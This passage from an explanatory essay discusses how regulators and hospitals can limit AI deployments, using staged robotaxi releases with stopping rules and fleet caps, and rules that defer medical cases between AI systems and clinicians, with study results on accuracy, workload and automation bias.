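The vehicle also has to stay inside its domain, which the Waymo that blocked a lane near the Golden Gate Bridge failed to do. A car that meets sudden rain can't leave the road immediately, and stopping in the wrong place can create a new hazard.

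California narrowed Waymo's deployment by banning freeway driving after the cars had failed there, but it let the company keep its city service, where the evidence of a benefit is strongest. Each later expansion needs its own evidence because, as Koopman notes, new equipment and new operating areas can make past crash data less informative, just as software updates do.

### Releasing in stages

A cap on fleet size limits the harm from an undetected fault, as Waymo's caps on mileage do. When RAND examined American exemptions from vehicle safety standards, each exemption let a company sell 2,500 non-conforming vehicles a year. Proposals would have raised this limit to 100,000 at once, or to 25,000 at first and more later. If each vehicle drove 10,000 miles a year and caused one more injury per million miles than an ordinary car, 2,500 vehicles would cause 25 extra injuries a year and 100,000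 would cause 1,000.

A stopping rule specifies in advance which results would halt the release. Suppose human drivers would have 12 injury crashes over the 4 million miles of a first stage, and the company may expand only if its cars have six or fewer. The table shows how often cars of different quality would pass by chance.

| Cars' true crash rate | Expected crashes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
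| Same as human drivers | 12 | 5% |
| 10% lower | 10.8 | 9% |
| 50% lower | 6 | 61% |
| 80% lower | 2.4 | 99% |

Very little is lost by applying this rule to a car as good as Waymo's appears to be, but the rule would usually hold back a car only slightly better than humans. The regulator could let such a car continue at the same scale while it gathers more data. Halting the deployment altogether would be harder to defend, because seven crashes when 12 were expected is still encouraging.

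The rule would also miss rare failures, so the company needs another trigger for repeated failures of the same kind, such as a second instance of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. That trigger might pause only the affected routes.

A stage takes less time with a larger fleet. If each car drives 40,000 miles a year, 100 cars need a year to complete 4 million miles and 1,000 cars need about five weeks. The expected harm before the first review is the same for both fleets, so a larger first fleet can reduce the delay, as long as crash reports arrive quickly enough for the company to stop in time.

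*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar choice for businesses adopting AI. In its model, a limited pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns to do exceeds the pilot's cost. The model is based on business value, so a regulator using it would also have to account for injuries to people outside the firm.

### Leaving some cases to people

Deferral narrows a deployment one case at a time. For a case with recorded characteristics *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the AI system's predicted failure rate and *h*(*x*) the human one. If every failure does equal harm, the rule is:

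use the AI system if *a*(*x*) < *h*(*x*); otherwise, give the case to a person

If the predictions are right, the overall failure rate is then the average across cases of the lower of the two rates, so it can't exceed the rate for the AI system alone or for people alone. In the 1,000-case example, the rule gives group A to the system and leaves group B with people, as in the earlier arrangement. This results in 16 failures, compared with 20 under full deployment, and neither group's risk rises.

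This arrangement meets the group-by-group bar but may still fail the case-by-case one. Up to four of the eight newly harmed people remain in group A, and an evaluator who knew only the failure rates couldn't rule out that all 11 of the system's failures there were new. Deferral also gives up any cases in group B where the system would have succeeded and people fail.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) explains that many deferral systems minimise a total cost that includes clinicians' time. If *c* is the cost of giving a case to a person, the rule becomes *a*(*x*) < *h*(*x*) + *c*. If a hospital valued the time saved on 100 cases as highly as avoiding five failures, *c* would be 5 percentage points. Group B would then go to the AI system, because the system's 9% failure rate for that group is below 10%, the human rate of 5% plus *c*.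 The rule would therefore permit the extra risk that deferral was meant to prevent. A hospital that wants to protect each group has to leave *c* out, or apply it only after ruling out any rise in a group's risk.

Sun and colleagues tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI advice. They trained a model to choose between the AI system and the radiologists, then added a third option, a radiologist with AI advice. They repeated the test on two larger sets of images, simulating the AI system's answers and the effect of its advice.

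| Accuracy | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Plain deferral | Deferral with optional advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 X-rays with real readings | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, plain deferral did no better than the AI system, perhaps because there were too few images for the model to learn which reader was better. The version with optional advice passed 38.2% of cases to radiologists. These results use the combined answers of several radiologists, so they don't show how well the method would work with a single doctor on duty.

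Other studies have measured how much work deferral saves. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial of 31,301 women in which an AI system cleared low-risk mammograms alone and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to France's Institut national du cancer. The same women's mammograms also went through ordinary double reading in parallel, so researchers can count the cancers that only one method found.

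*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated liver cancer screening in which radiologists checked scans that the AI models had judged free of lesions or not in need of recall, to avoid missing cancers. This cut the radiologists' workload by 54.5%, with non-inferior sensitivity and better specificity.

### When deferral fails

A deferral system has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. CoDoC, a medical system described in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), uses an AI model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or send an image to a clinician. But a model can be confident and wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites studies in which medical models rarely abstained when it mattered clinically. Poorly calibrated confidence could also make abstaining harmful for under-represented conditions, even when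 the average calibration error looked small.

Sorting mistakes can quickly erase the benefit. If the hospital sends a random 10% of each group to the wrong reader, group A averages 14.4 failures and group B averages 5.4. The total of 19.8 is barely better than full deployment, and group B's risk is slightly higher than with people alone. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared models trained to defer with models that estimate their own uncertainty, on data both like and unlike their training data. It found the uncertainty estimates promising, but a hospital would still need to test them on its own patients.

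People may also perform differently when an AI system defers a case to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI system was usually wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its advice. Hiding the bad advice recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who read that the model "defers to you" more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did.

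This undermines the deferral rule's assumption that *h*(*x*) stays the same. The experiment also used known diagnoses to decide which advice to hide, but a real system would have to guess. A hospital should therefore measure how clinicians perform on deferred cases rather than rely on their results from before the system arrived.

Loss of practice could raise *h*(*x*) too. In the example, people go from handling 1,000 cases to 100. If their failure rate in group B rose above 5%, the arrangement would no longer meet the group-by-group bar, and at 9% it would be no better than full deployment. AI can also improve people's skills. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians who received AI alerts learned to avoid common mistakes before an alert appeared. But those clinicians were still seeing patients themselves, so the finding may not apply to people who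 handle only the cases a machine turns down.

Anyone left out of a narrower deployment also misses its benefits. Group B gets none of group A's improvement, and its members may wait longer for a doctor. For someone who can't drive and has no other transport, the alternative to a robotaxi may be staying at home, so comparing crash rates leaves out part of the loss. *Regulating Robotaxis* adds that a disabled person who needs help boarding could be worse off if robotaxis replaced public transport, which has stricter accessibility requirements. A city that excludes such passengers from a robotaxi service for their safety would need to keep public transport running.
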